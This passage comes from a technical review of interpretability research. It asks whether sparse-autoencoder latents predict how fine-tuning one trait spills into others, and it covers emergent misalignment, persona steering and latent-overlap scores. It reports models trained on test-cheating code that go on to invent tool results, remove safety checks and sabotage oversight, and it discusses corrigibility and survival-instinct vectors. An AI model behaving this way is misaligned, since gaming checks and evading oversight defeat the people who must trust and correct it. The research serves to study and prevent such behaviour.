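In another case, latent #10 indicated spillover that the main test missed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheat, for instance by altering the tests that check the code. The model scored 0% on the main test's 44 prompts, but latent #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. Further tests then found that the cheating model was more likely to invent results from tools it could not use, remove safety checks, and make up facts about events after its training data ended.

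After a few steps of fine-tuning on human-written answers, whether good or bad, GPT-4o gave answers that were often garbled and occasionally malicious, but latent #10, the toxic persona latent, was not very active. Wang and colleagues consider this a different phenomenon, because fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned once they excluded models that had become too incoherent. Still, a judge that scores malice without checking coherence would record spillover here, and the latent would not predict it.

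Latent #10 also stayed elevated after a misaligned model was repaired. After 35 further training steps on correct health advice, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time, but the latent had fallen only part of the way back to its original level.

### Different latents, different misbehaviours

A single misalignment score does not show which kind of bad behaviour a model has learned, so Wang and colleagues tested each model on several categories and compared the profiles. Steering with latent #10 made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors. Steering with #31, one of the sarcasm latents, could produce factual errors. Latent #55 had the largest effect on absurd or satirical answers.

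The fine-tuned models differed in similar ways. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate #31 and #55 and gave more absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, which responds to understatement, and recommended fewer illegal acts. The insecure-code models had the most unusual profile, with fewer factual errors and more talk of control or violations of privacy. No model's profile matched that of any single latent, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the latents combine.

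Further latents appeared in the cheating experiment. One that responds to characters deceiving each other was the second most effective at making GPT-4o invent tool results, and one for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at making it sabotage oversight. Latent #10 increased sabotage and made-up facts but not invented tool results.

These profiles are the best reason to look at latents. Recommendations of crime are the thing to watch for if an edit raises latent #10, and factual errors if it raises #31. A cosine between two trait vectors can't separate those cases because it adds all the latents' contributions together.

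The profiles are also evidence against counting latents equally. Suppose one edit shares only #10 with the trait of recommending crimes, and another shares #249, #269 and #401. By count, the second edit is more likely to affect that trait, but the steering tests suggest the first is, since #10 has the strongest effect on misalignment and is known to raise illegal recommendations. A useful score would need to weight each latent by its measured effect on the target trait.

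Misalignment's similarity across subjects is weaker evidence for latents, because an ordinary trait vector captures much of it too. Soligo and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, built a difference-of-means vector for misalignment. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better. If one direction has these effects, the cosine between trait vectors should detect much of the similarity between bad medical advice and bad legal advice. Latents can add information about how one misbehaviour differs from another.

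The way the latents were selected is a further problem for forecasting. Wang and colleagues found their ten latents by searching for ones that changed a behaviour they had already observed. They also ranked latents using only the training examples, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and the three sarcasm latents then came between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million, but two of the other six fell outside the top 1,000. This method also still requires fine-tuning the model first.

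A list of rising latents also leaves out those that fall. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activations dropped most after training on bad advice. Several represent helpful-assistant personas, and the experiments link them causally to aligned behaviour. Two edits that weaken the same assistant latents could therefore have similar side effects, even if they strengthen different misaligned personas.

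### Replications in open-weight models

An early partial replication used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with SAEs of 131,072 latents. The researchers fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and subtracted the mean activations before training from those after it. They compared this difference with every decoder direction and kept the 200 latents with the highest cosine similarity. They then chose ten of these by hand for each model, including latents for evil jailbreak characters and psychological manipulation in Llama, and for sadism, fictional villains and sarcasm in Qwen. Switching off those ten in one layer made misaligned answers much less common, though some remained.

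Fine-tuning on good medical advice raised many of the same latents. The increase was smaller than with bad advice, but the researchers still found it surprisingly large. One tentative guess is that the original chat model suppresses these latents so heavily that almost any fine-tuning lets them recover a little. That would fit the drift Hunter and colleagues measured, where some traits move under nearly every edit. A list of latents that rise during fine-tuning therefore needs a comparison with harmless fine-tuning on the same subject.

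In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmful and harmless versions of medical, legal and security data, then subtracted the harmless model's latent activations from the harmful model's. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no evident connection to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. But in all four models, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play went up, and latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity went down.

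Vetter and colleagues then chose about 30 latents per model based on their descriptions and steered the harmless models with each one. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned. In the steering tests, no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one latent | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
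| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Three of the four effective Llama latents and one of the five effective Qwen latents also appeared in the earlier replication, which selected its latents differently. This overlap makes it less likely that these latents are an artifact of one selection method.

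Only 25 of the 126 candidates caused misalignment, and how far a latent had risen did not correlate with how much misalignment it caused. The latents' descriptions were more informative. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200. The highest misalignment rate a random latent produced while the output stayed coherent averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for latents picked by description. A count of shared latents ignores descriptions, so it would leave out the information that was most useful here for finding latents that cause misalignment.

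Three latents from Gemma 3 show how little presence on several lists has to do with strength:

| Latent | Rank after medical training | Rank after legal training | Rank after security training | Highest misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 120 | 87 | 92 | 62.1% |
| Sarcastic asides | 24 | 30 | 32 | 11.3% |
| Advocacy of lethal force | 4,063 | 200 | fell | 12.5% |

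With a cutoff of 200, the jailbreak persona and sarcasm latents both count as shared by all three edits, although one is more than five times as effective as the other. The lethal-force latent isn't shared by any two edits, but it is slightly more effective than the sarcasm latent.

How strongly a latent causes misalignment also does not predict how well steering it removes misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the latent that most effectively caused misalignment did not reliably repair models misaligned on different subjects. Raising a latent that the harmful training had suppressed sometimes worked better. In Llama, strengthening a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that repair works best when the latent matches the mechanism behind the model's misalignment. Forecasts may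 therefore need to compare different latents for an edit that raises a trait than for one that lowers it.

Some spillover may not involve a persona latent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as shifting the assistant towards a darker one. Many traits could then change together, even if they share no latent, because the model is worse at keeping to any character.

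### Holding latents down during training

Steering shows what happens when an experimenter increases a latent's activation. A stricter test is to keep the latent from changing during fine-tuning and see whether the spillover still appears. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE for the 20th of its 32 layers.

They first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice and listed the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most. They steered with each, looking for latents that could make the original model misaligned and also make the misaligned model better. After adjusting the steering strength for each latent separately, they kept 20. Then they started again from the original model and fine-tuned it with an extra penalty:

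L_total = L_SFT + λ L_block

L_SFT is the usual training error, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and L_block is the average over the tokens of the training answers of

Σ_{k∈K⁺} max(0, z_k − z_k^base)² + Σ_{k∈K⁻} max(0, z_k^base − z_k)²

K⁺ contains the selected latents that rise with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that fall. z_k^base is the strength of latent k in an untouched copy of the model given the same text. If a K⁺ latent has strength 0.5 in the copy and 0.8 in the model being trained, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the penalty. If its strength drops to 0.3, it adds nothing. The penalty lets the model use these latents as much as before and doesn't restrict anything outside the 20.

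The aim was for the model to keep giving bad financial advice but behave well elsewhere. On 29 test prompts not used to choose the latents, ordinary fine-tuning produced 40% misaligned answers. With λ at 1,000, the rate fell to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the 20th worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping coherence close to normal.

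The 20 latents came from a model trained on financial advice, but they also worked for other subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six domains. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common, and the models became 4% less successful, in relative terms, at the bad behaviour they were meant to learn. This is strong evidence that different edits produce the same spillover through some of the same latents.

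They also varied the set of latents, and the results bear directly on how an overlap score should work:

- Restraining 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment.
- Restraining the 20 that had shifted most, without any steering test, helped only partly.
- Shuffling which latents the penalty stopped from rising and which from falling made it much less effective, so a score that ignores signs would lose information.
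- Restraining more of the selected latents worked better, with a sharp improvement between 10 and 13. The three latents added at that point had little effect when restrained alone.

The last result is the best argument for counting latents in some way. It suggests that the latents have a combined effect, and that a forecast based on the strongest one or two would miss part of it. But the number mattered only among latents that had passed a steering test, whereas a plain overlap score counts every latent on both lists.

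Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared restraining latents with several other methods, including one that steers with a single direction during training to prevent a shift towards an unwanted trait. Restraining latents reduced misalignment more at similar levels of success on the intended task. In this comparison, a set of latents controlled spillover better than a single direction, but the experiment did not test whether latents also predict spillover better.

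Nadaf looked for the shared structure before any fine-tuning and without an SAE. The experiment ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, with an instruction that described the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects. The sets of directions for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. Directions for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so high overlap alone does not indicate a harmful persona. Removing the shared persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But with the persona directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The edit and its spillover may depend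 on the same directions in that model, whereas the penalty on 20 latents left most of the edit intact.

The penalty stops working if training continues long enough. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for a second pass through the financial data with λ at 3,000, and about 32% of answers were misaligned again. The penalty stayed close to zero on the training answers throughout, so the 20 latents were still constrained. Anyone forecasting from those latents alone would have predicted almost no spillover.

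To locate the remaining misalignment, they replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model for every token the model generated. The misaligned answers disappeared, so the cause still passed through that layer, along directions outside the first set of 20. A new search at layer 20 found other latents that could cause and repair misalignment, with an average effect a little over half that of the first set. Restraining a combined set of 100 latents kept misalignment lower over repeated passes.

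## Turning a trait vector into a list of latents

The latents in the emergent-misalignment studies came from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A forecast has to be made before the model is edited, so its latents must come from the trait vector or from the texts used to compute it. At least five methods can extract them, and these methods can give very different lists for the same trait.

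### Feeding the vector to the encoder

A trait vector has as many entries as an activation, so the obvious move is to put it through the SAE's encoder as if it were one:

z = σ(W_enc v + b_enc)

The output is a list of latents with their strengths, computed in a fraction of a second. But Mayne, Yang and Mahdi showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) that the list mostly reflects the SAE rather than the trait.

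Their main example was corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They built the vector from 290 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to being less helpful to users on a free subscription. They ran each question twice, once ending with the letter of the corrigible answer and once with the other letter. The vector is the mean difference in activations between the two runs, measured at the final letter. It came from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the layer where steering worked best. The SAE for that layer has 16,384 latents, of which about 173 are active on a typical token.

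For comparison, they encoded a vector of zeros. It stands for no trait at all, so whatever the encoder returns must come from the bias b_enc. These are the five strongest latents for the zero vector and three of the traits, with their strengths:

| Zero vector | Corrigibility | Sycophancy | Survival instinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 (89.06) | 4888 (95.04) | 4888 (90.90) | 4888 (91.37) |
| 15603 (35.94) | 15603 (36.34) | 15603 (36.69) | 15603 (36.46) |
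| 7589 (19.80) | 12695 (22.64) | 7589 (19.32) | 7589 (19.59) |
| 15471 (11.84) | 7589 (18.89) | 15471 (12.38) | 15471 (11.82) |
| 2350 (10.74) | 2350 (11.35) | 2350 (10.52) | 2350 (11.56) |

Latents 4888 and 15603 ranked highest for all seven behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested. Sycophancy and survival instinct have the same five latents, so counting shared latents would not distinguish these traits from each other or from a zero vector.

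One problem is that all seven vectors were far shorter than ordinary activations, so the term W_enc v is small and the encoder's bias determines the result. Scaling the vector up doesn't help, because ordinary activations also contain components that are present whatever the text is about. Along the direction of latent 4888, those components are strongly negative, and the SAE has learned a large positive bias that brings the total back to about zero. A trait vector is a difference between two activations, so these constant components cancel out, but the encoder still adds the bias that was learned to offset them.

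The other fault is that an encoder can't return a negative strength. Some latents are more active in the corrigible answers and others in the non-corrigible ones, so describing the difference accurately requires both positive and negative numbers. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the non-corrigible kind, and the encoder gives these latents zero.

A missing negative can also produce a false positive for another latent. Latent 14004 is strongly active on non-corrigible prompts and inactive on corrigible ones, so the corrigibility vector points away from it. Latent 3517 is rarely active on either. But the two latents have a cosine of −0.82, so a vector that points away from 14004 points towards 3517. The encoder therefore lists 3517 as part of corrigibility.

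Mayne and colleagues think these faults may explain some puzzling earlier results. One team decomposed a steering vector in GPT-2 XL and found that deleting seemingly irrelevant latents sometimes improved the steering. Another found that vectors rebuilt from their latents were much worse than the originals at making a model translate from English to Spanish.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the first fault by training a new SAE, without a decoder bias, on steering vectors instead of activations, so the SAE decomposes the kind of vector it was trained on. Latent strengths still can't be negative, so a vector that points away from a concept needs a separate latent for the opposite concept.

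### Ranking latents by cosine

Another option is to ignore the encoder and take the cosine similarity between the trait vector and every decoder direction d_k:

s_k = cos(v, d_k)

The scores don't include the encoder's bias, and they can be negative. The partial replication in Llama and Qwen used this method for its lists of 200 latents.

The scores are often small. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) applied the method to a Qwen2.5-7B model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice. It used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two versions of a model. The latent most closely tied to the misalignment also had the highest cosines with the persona vectors, at only 0.171 for a toxic persona and 0.175 for a refusal persona. Earlier work had reported values close to 0.4. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine with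 an absolute value of about 0.017, so 0.17 is clearly more than chance. But the share of a vector's squared length that one direction covers is the square of the cosine, which is about 3% here and 16% at 0.4, so any one latent leaves most of the trait vector unexplained.

Ranking also counts the same part of a trait vector more than once. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the dictionary held the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A trait vector of (0.6, 0.8) has cosines of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with these directions. The last latent reproduces the vector exactly, but the other two also score high. Similarly, a ranking for corrigibility could include latent 14004 with a minus sign and latent 3517 with a plus sign, although only 14004 differs much between the two sets of prompts.

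### Fitting a sparse sum

To avoid counting twice, one can look for a few latents that add up to the trait vector. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem, which is to choose the coefficients a that minimize

½ ‖v − W_dec a‖² + λ ‖a‖₁

The first term measures how badly the sum fits. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them above zero. An SAE's encoder approximates this calculation in a single pass. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this approximation weak and tries replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, while keeping the trained decoder as the dictionary. Gradient pursuit repeatedly selects the direction that best matches whatever is still unexplained, then adjusts the coefficients. In the two-dimensional example, it would pick (0.6, 0.8) and stop.

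*Line of Sight* (2025) solves a similar problem for concept vectors in models that handle images and text. It uses gradient descent to raise the cosine between the sum and the concept vector while keeping the number of latents low. The number of latents needed gives some idea of how well the dictionary covers the concept.

These methods don't use the encoder's bias, so the zero-vector problem disappears, but the sign problem can remain. For example, if two latents have a cosine of −0.82 and the trait vector is exactly opposite to the first, a method that allows negative coefficients can fit the vector perfectly with −1 times the first latent. A method that doesn't allow them can use 0.82 times the second latent, which covers 67% of the squared length. That fit looks decent but uses the wrong latent. Real vectors are less clear-cut, so even a signed fit may not distinguish "less of 14004"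 from "more of 3517". Checking the texts would resolve this, but these methods use only the vector.

A closer fit doesn't guarantee more useful latents either. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews SAEs whose encoders use matching pursuit, a simpler relative of gradient pursuit. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs reconstruct activations better than ordinary SAEs but do worse at sparse probing, a test of how well a handful of latents can detect a concept. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, though, slower and more thorough encoders made the probes more selective.

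### Encoding the texts before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues proposed a way round both faults, which is to encode the two contrasting texts separately and subtract afterwards:

Δ_k = (1/N) Σ_i (z_k,i⁺ − z_k,i⁻)

Here N is the number of text pairs, and z_k,i⁺ and z_k,i⁻ are the strengths of latent k in the two texts of pair i. The encoder now receives only ordinary activations, which include the constant components that its bias offsets. The subtraction happens after encoding, so Δ_k can be negative. Latent 14004 has a large negative value, and latent 3517 has a value near zero because it is rarely active in either text.

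They used this calculation to check how common negative values are. Of the 100 latents with the largest differences, between 44 (for survival instinct) and 58 (for corrigibility) were negative. Any method that can list only positive latents therefore misses about half of what distinguishes the texts.

The result is closely related to the trait vector. Every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error e, and the constant b_dec cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

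v = W_dec Δ + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the average errors on the two sets of texts. The signed list describes the trait vector except for whatever the dictionary reconstructs worse in one set than in the other. This is the cost that Mayne and colleagues point out: each pair needs two encodings, and both bring in errors. If the dictionary has no latent for some important part of a trait, that part ends up in the error term. They left open whether steering with W_dec Δ works as well as steering with v. Anyone computing an overlap score could run that check first, and a large difference would mean that the list has missed something that matters.

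The order of averaging and encoding also matters. Courtis and Hu average the activations first and then encode the two averages. Suppose a latent's input, before the ReLU, is 3 in one answer and −1 in four others. Encoding each answer gives strengths of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.6. Averaging first gives an input of −0.2, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the latent drops off the list. Averaging first can therefore easily miss a persona that appears strongly in only a few answers.

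In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) measured a related effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a share of the squared length, their ordinary SAE's error was 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. An SAE they trained on such averages had an error of 0.097. Courtis and Hu average over prompts rather than over the tokens of one reply, so their error may be different, but their averages are also unlike anything in the SAE's training data.

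Later work has adapted the subtraction in several ways. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes it as a baseline for steering robots. This baseline drops latents that are rarely active or about equally active in both sets, then decodes the differences in the remaining latents into a steering vector. It also excludes any task where the SAE explains less than 80% of the variance, which is a sensible precaution given the error term above.

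*DeSRPA* (2026), a system for spoken role-play, learns a sparse change u to the latents for each of 30 personality facets. It minimizes

‖z + u − μ⁺‖² − ‖z + u − μ⁻‖² + L_LM + λ ‖u‖₁

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean latent activations at the two poles of the facet. When the squares are multiplied out, the first two terms reduce to −2u · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) plus a constant. So the method pushes u along the same difference of means, while L_LM protects the quality of the text and λ limits how many latents change. The resulting list could leave out a latent with a large difference if changing it spoils the writing.

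Mayne and colleagues point out that if two latents point in opposite directions, adding the same vector might strengthen one in some contexts and weaken the other elsewhere. The latents that a trait edit changes may then depend on the prompt, which is a difficulty for a list made by any method.

### Personality traits, one at a time

Personality studies from 2026 use versions of this subtraction, but they choose latents to control one trait well, and their lists are hard to compare across traits.

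Courtis and Hu make two lists for each Big Five trait, one of latents to strengthen and one of latents to weaken. They use a grid search to choose the length of the lists and how strongly to adjust the latents. The search favors settings that produce text resembling examples of the trait, and penalizes those that lower the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Extraversion has 9 latents to strengthen and 4 to weaken, and conscientiousness has 18 and 21. Openness has 25 to strengthen, the most of any trait and the upper end of the initial search range.

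The long list for openness did not produce a strong effect. Judge models picked out the steered text in 94% of trials for conscientiousness but only 50% for openness, and for human judges the figures were 98% and 30%. List length is evidently a poor guide to how well the latents control the trait. Unequal lengths also limit the Jaccard index. Even if all 13 extraversion latents were among the 39 for conscientiousness, the index would be only 13/39, or a third.

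Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, selected latents by how often they were active instead of how strongly. For each Big Five trait, they generated 500 pairs of sentences that begin with the same situation and end with opposite reactions. After a break-up, for example, one person offers warm reassurance and the other prefers logic to comfort. They kept a latent as a candidate if it was active in at least 80 more sentences in one set than in the other, and in at least 20% of one set. Then they steered with the candidates and checked whether the answers changed coherently along the trait.

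Three psychologists reviewed 723 of the candidate latents and accepted 138 (19%), while a judge model accepted 286. The 19% is close to the share Vetter and colleagues found for misalignment. One candidate for conscientiousness was active in 88.4% of the conscientious sentences and 9.6% of the others, yet steering with it barely changed what the model wrote.

Their follow-up, *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), studies one latent per trait. The five latents stayed above the thresholds when the researchers reworded all the sentences, so the latents probably respond to more than particular words. Steering moved each trait in both directions on a test where the model gives advice in everyday situations, though openness hardly changed. The share of extraverted choices rose from 0.45 to 0.66 with steering in one direction and fell to 0.40 in the other. For openness,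 the baseline was 0.52 and the steered values were 0.54 and 0.52.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* reports only the steered trait's score on that test, so there is no cross-effect matrix for the Big Five. It does report results for social skills. Raising agreeableness lowered the score for managing details from 0.50 to 0.37, and raising extraversion lowered it to 0.41. The fractions suggest a test of only about 54 questions, so the second drop is around five answers. Still, the two edits seem to share a side effect, and counting shared latents could not have predicted it. All five trait latents come from different layers (agreeableness from layer 9, extraversion from layer 13), and each layer has its own SAE with its own dictionary, so the overlap between any two traits is zero whatever the model does.

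Most of this work concerns personality, but the procedure can also find latents for values. In a pilot for *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues used 320 pairs of individualist and collectivist reactions. Steering with one latent from layer 22 made the model call self-reliance "of paramount importance" at one extreme and prefer interdependence at the other. They checked each latent with a single question.

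Der and colleagues come closest to providing comparable lists, because they used the same layer and SAE for eight traits: evil, hallucination, sycophancy, poetic, theatrical, paranoid, concise and quantitative. For each trait, they generated two sets of replies under opposite instructions and computed the ratio of each latent's average activation in the two sets. They excluded latents active in more than 20% of ordinary replies and listed the ten with the highest ratios.

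In the ordinary SAE's lists, a latent for a jailbroken AI that generates dangerous or offensive content appears under evil, hallucination, sycophancy and paranoid. It ranks first for sycophancy, ahead of a latent for encouraging phrases. A second jailbreak latent appears under evil, hallucination and paranoid. By a simple count, evil and sycophancy share two of their ten latents, which would suggest that making a model more flattering also makes it somewhat more malicious.

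That may be true, but Der and colleagues didn't steer with any of these latents or measure spillover between the traits. The jailbreak latent might instead respond to any instruction to misbehave. The sycophancy prompt tells the model to agree with users even when they are wrong, and the hallucination prompt tells it to make up facts. Other shared latents are harder to explain. In the SAE for averaged turns, a latent for "mixed safety refusals and borderline harmful content" is among the top ten for theatrical, concise and quantitative replies. Der and colleagues acknowledge that some of their latents have no clear connection to the trait.

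Ranking by ratio has its own drawbacks here. A latent that goes from 0.001 to 0.2 has a ratio of 200, while one that goes from 5 to 8 has a ratio of 1.6, although the second adds far more to the activation. The top of the ranking also contains only latents that rise with the trait. Because Der and colleagues sum each latent's activation over the whole reply, a trait that makes replies longer can also raise the ratios of latents otherwise unrelated to the trait.

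### Reading a probe's weights

The remaining approach is to train a classifier on the latents. Given the strengths z of all latents in a text, it estimates the probability that the text shows the trait:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + c)))

Training on labelled texts sets the constant c and the weights w, usually with a penalty that leaves most of the weights at zero. The latents with non-zero weights, whether positive or negative, form the list. *SAE-SSV* (2025) uses a related supervised method to steer sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning through a small set of task-relevant latents. Another study turned probe weights into steering vectors for agent traits.

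A probe's weights measure how useful each latent is for recognizing a trait, and the conscientiousness latent that failed its steering test would be very useful for that. Redundant latents can also hide overlap between traits. GPT-4o's SAE has at least three sarcasm latents, and a sparse probe may need only one of them. If the probe for humour uses one and the probe for disdain uses another, the lists have no latent in common even though both traits involve sarcasm.

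### A list that two traits can share

Encoding first and subtracting afterwards works best for an overlap score. It gives each latent a value based on its activations on the texts, and it doesn't drop a latent because a similar one is already on the list. The traits need to use the same layer and SAE, and encoding each text before averaging is safer. As with fine-tuning, a harmless comparison would help identify latents that appear for almost any contrast. Here, the comparison would use pairs of instructions that differ in a way unrelated to the traits. Most latents on the list would still need a steering test.

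The overlap score has to keep each latent's sign. Suppose someone builds a vector for modesty from modest and arrogant replies, and one for arrogance from the same replies with the roles swapped. The two lists contain the same latents with every sign reversed. A score that ignores signs shows perfect overlap and predicts that making the model more modest will make it more arrogant. If the negative entries are dropped instead, the lists share no latents and the score predicts no effect. When the signs are kept, every shared latent correctly predicts that one trait should fall as the other rises.

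## Scoring the overlap between two traits

Encoding the texts before subtracting gives each trait a list of latents with signed coefficients. An overlap score turns two of these lists into one number. The choice of score matters because two reasonable scores can rank the same pairs of traits in opposite orders.

### Five scores

Trait A is the source and trait B is the target. A's list has n_A latents, B's list has n_B, and s latents appear on both. Latent i has coefficient a_i for trait A and b_i for trait B.

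| Score | Formula | Same in both directions? | Can predict a decrease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | s | yes | no |
| Jaccard index | s / (n_A + n_B − s) | yes | no |
| Containment | s / n_B | no | no |
| Signed weighted overlap | Σ a_i b_i | yes | yes |
| Effect-weighted overlap | Σ a_i g_i | no | yes |

In the last row, g_i is the effect of latent i on the target trait. An experimenter can measure it by steering with that latent alone and dividing the change in the judge's score for B by the step size.

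The raw count of shared latents grows with the length of the lists, which makes it hard to compare across traits. The Jaccard index corrects for this by dividing the count by the number of distinct latents across both lists. Containment divides by the length of the target's list only, which gives the share of the target's latents that the edit involves. For example, if the source has 200 latents and they include 8 of the target's 10, the Jaccard index is 8/202, or 0.04, and the containment is 0.8. If the narrow trait is the source instead, containment drops to 8/200, which is also 0.04. This asymmetry is plausible, since a broad edit could easily affect a narrow trait more than a narrow edit affects a broad trait.

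If every list has the same length n, the number of shared latents s, the containment s/n and the Jaccard index s/(2n − s) all rank the pairs identically, because the last two rise whenever s does. Their values can still give very different impressions of the overlap. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) compared two ways of expanding a search query and found that they shared 23.25 of their top 32 latents on average, which is a containment of 0.73, while the mean Jaccard index was 0.572. The cosine between the latents' importance scores was higher, at 0.888. However, those scores were absolute values, so a latent that went up under one method and down under the other counted as agreement. Even two unrelated sets of normally distributed effects have a cosine of about 0.64 once their signs are removed.

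### What the scores add to cosine

To see how the scores relate to cosine similarity, write each trait vector as a sum of decoder directions plus a remainder:

v_A = Σ a_i d_i + e_A

v_B = Σ b_i d_i + e_B

Here d_i is the decoder direction of latent i, scaled to length one. The remainder e contains whatever the list leaves out, which includes the SAE's reconstruction error and every latent below the cut-off. Multiplying the two sums gives

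v_A · v_B = Σ a_i b_i + Σ_{i≠j} a_i b_j (d_i · d_j) + R

The first sum is the signed weighted overlap. Only shared latents contribute to it, because a latent missing from either list has a coefficient of zero in that list. The second sum contains the cross terms, which come from pairs of different latents whose directions are not at right angles. R is the sum of all products that involve a remainder.

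Now suppose that all the decoder directions are at right angles and that the lists leave nothing out. The cross terms and R disappear, and the length of each vector is the square root of its summed squared coefficients. Dividing by the two lengths gives

cos(v_A, v_B) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² · √Σ b_i²)

The normalised signed weighted overlap equals the cosine, because splitting the vectors into latents and summing their contributions returns the original number. Latents can only improve the forecast if the score uses information that is lost in the total. It could use the contributions that cancel each other out, or give more weight to latents with a larger effect on the target. A bare count of shared latents does neither, and it also discards the size and sign of every coefficient, so it could easily do worse than the cosine.

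Real dictionaries don't meet these conditions exactly. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured the cross terms for sentiment, topic and style in four diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many steps instead of generating text from left to right. Each vector was a sum of 20 latents, so there was no remainder. Across 42 comparisons, the average absolute cosine was 0.121. Without the shared latents, the average was 0.057 and the highest value was 0.145, so the cross terms in this experiment were mostly small. The paper also derives an upper limit on the cross terms from the decoder directions alone, but in 36 of the 42 cases the limit was 1 or more, which is uninformative because a cosine can't exceed 1.

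Sentiment and formality had the highest cosine with the shared latents included, at 0.734. Their lists had only 3 of 20 latents in common, a Jaccard index of 3/37, or 0.08. A few shared latents with large coefficients can evidently account for most of a high cosine, even when the two traits would seem nearly unrelated from the number of latents they share.

Cross terms can be large for particular latents, such as the pair with a cosine of −0.82 that Mayne and colleagues found. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, so the SAE uses two latents to represent opposite directions along one line. Suppose trait A raises one latent in such a pair by 1, trait B raises the other by 1, and the two decoder directions have a cosine of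 −0.9. The traits' lists share no latent, so comparing the lists misses the −0.9 that the pair contributes to the dot product. Merging the pair into one signed latent before scoring would fix this.

The part of each vector that its list of latents leaves out could matter more. If each list covers half of its vector's squared length, the dot product of the two remainders can add anything from −0.5 to 0.5 to the cosine. Some edits have no remainder. Courtis and Hu steer with a sum of decoder directions, each weighted by its latent's activation difference, so the list describes the whole edit.

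In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the Jaccard index with the cosine on the same pairs, though the pairs were words rather than traits. They ran words from classic psychology studies of categories, such as "hawk" and "penguin" for birds, through language models, grouped them by similarity and checked the groups against the human categories. The Jaccard index of active latents matched the human categories slightly less well than the cosine did, and it showed almost no correlation with people's ratings of how typical each word is of its category. It agreed more closely with the model's own cosine rankings than with the human ones, as one might expect, since it is roughly a cosine with information removed. This is only indirect evidence, because matching human categories is a different task from predicting spillover.

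### A worked example

Take a dictionary of four latents whose decoder directions have length one and are all at right angles. Three invented traits have these coefficients:

| Trait | Sarcasm | Friendliness | Wordplay | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: humour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B: disdain | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| C: mockery | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

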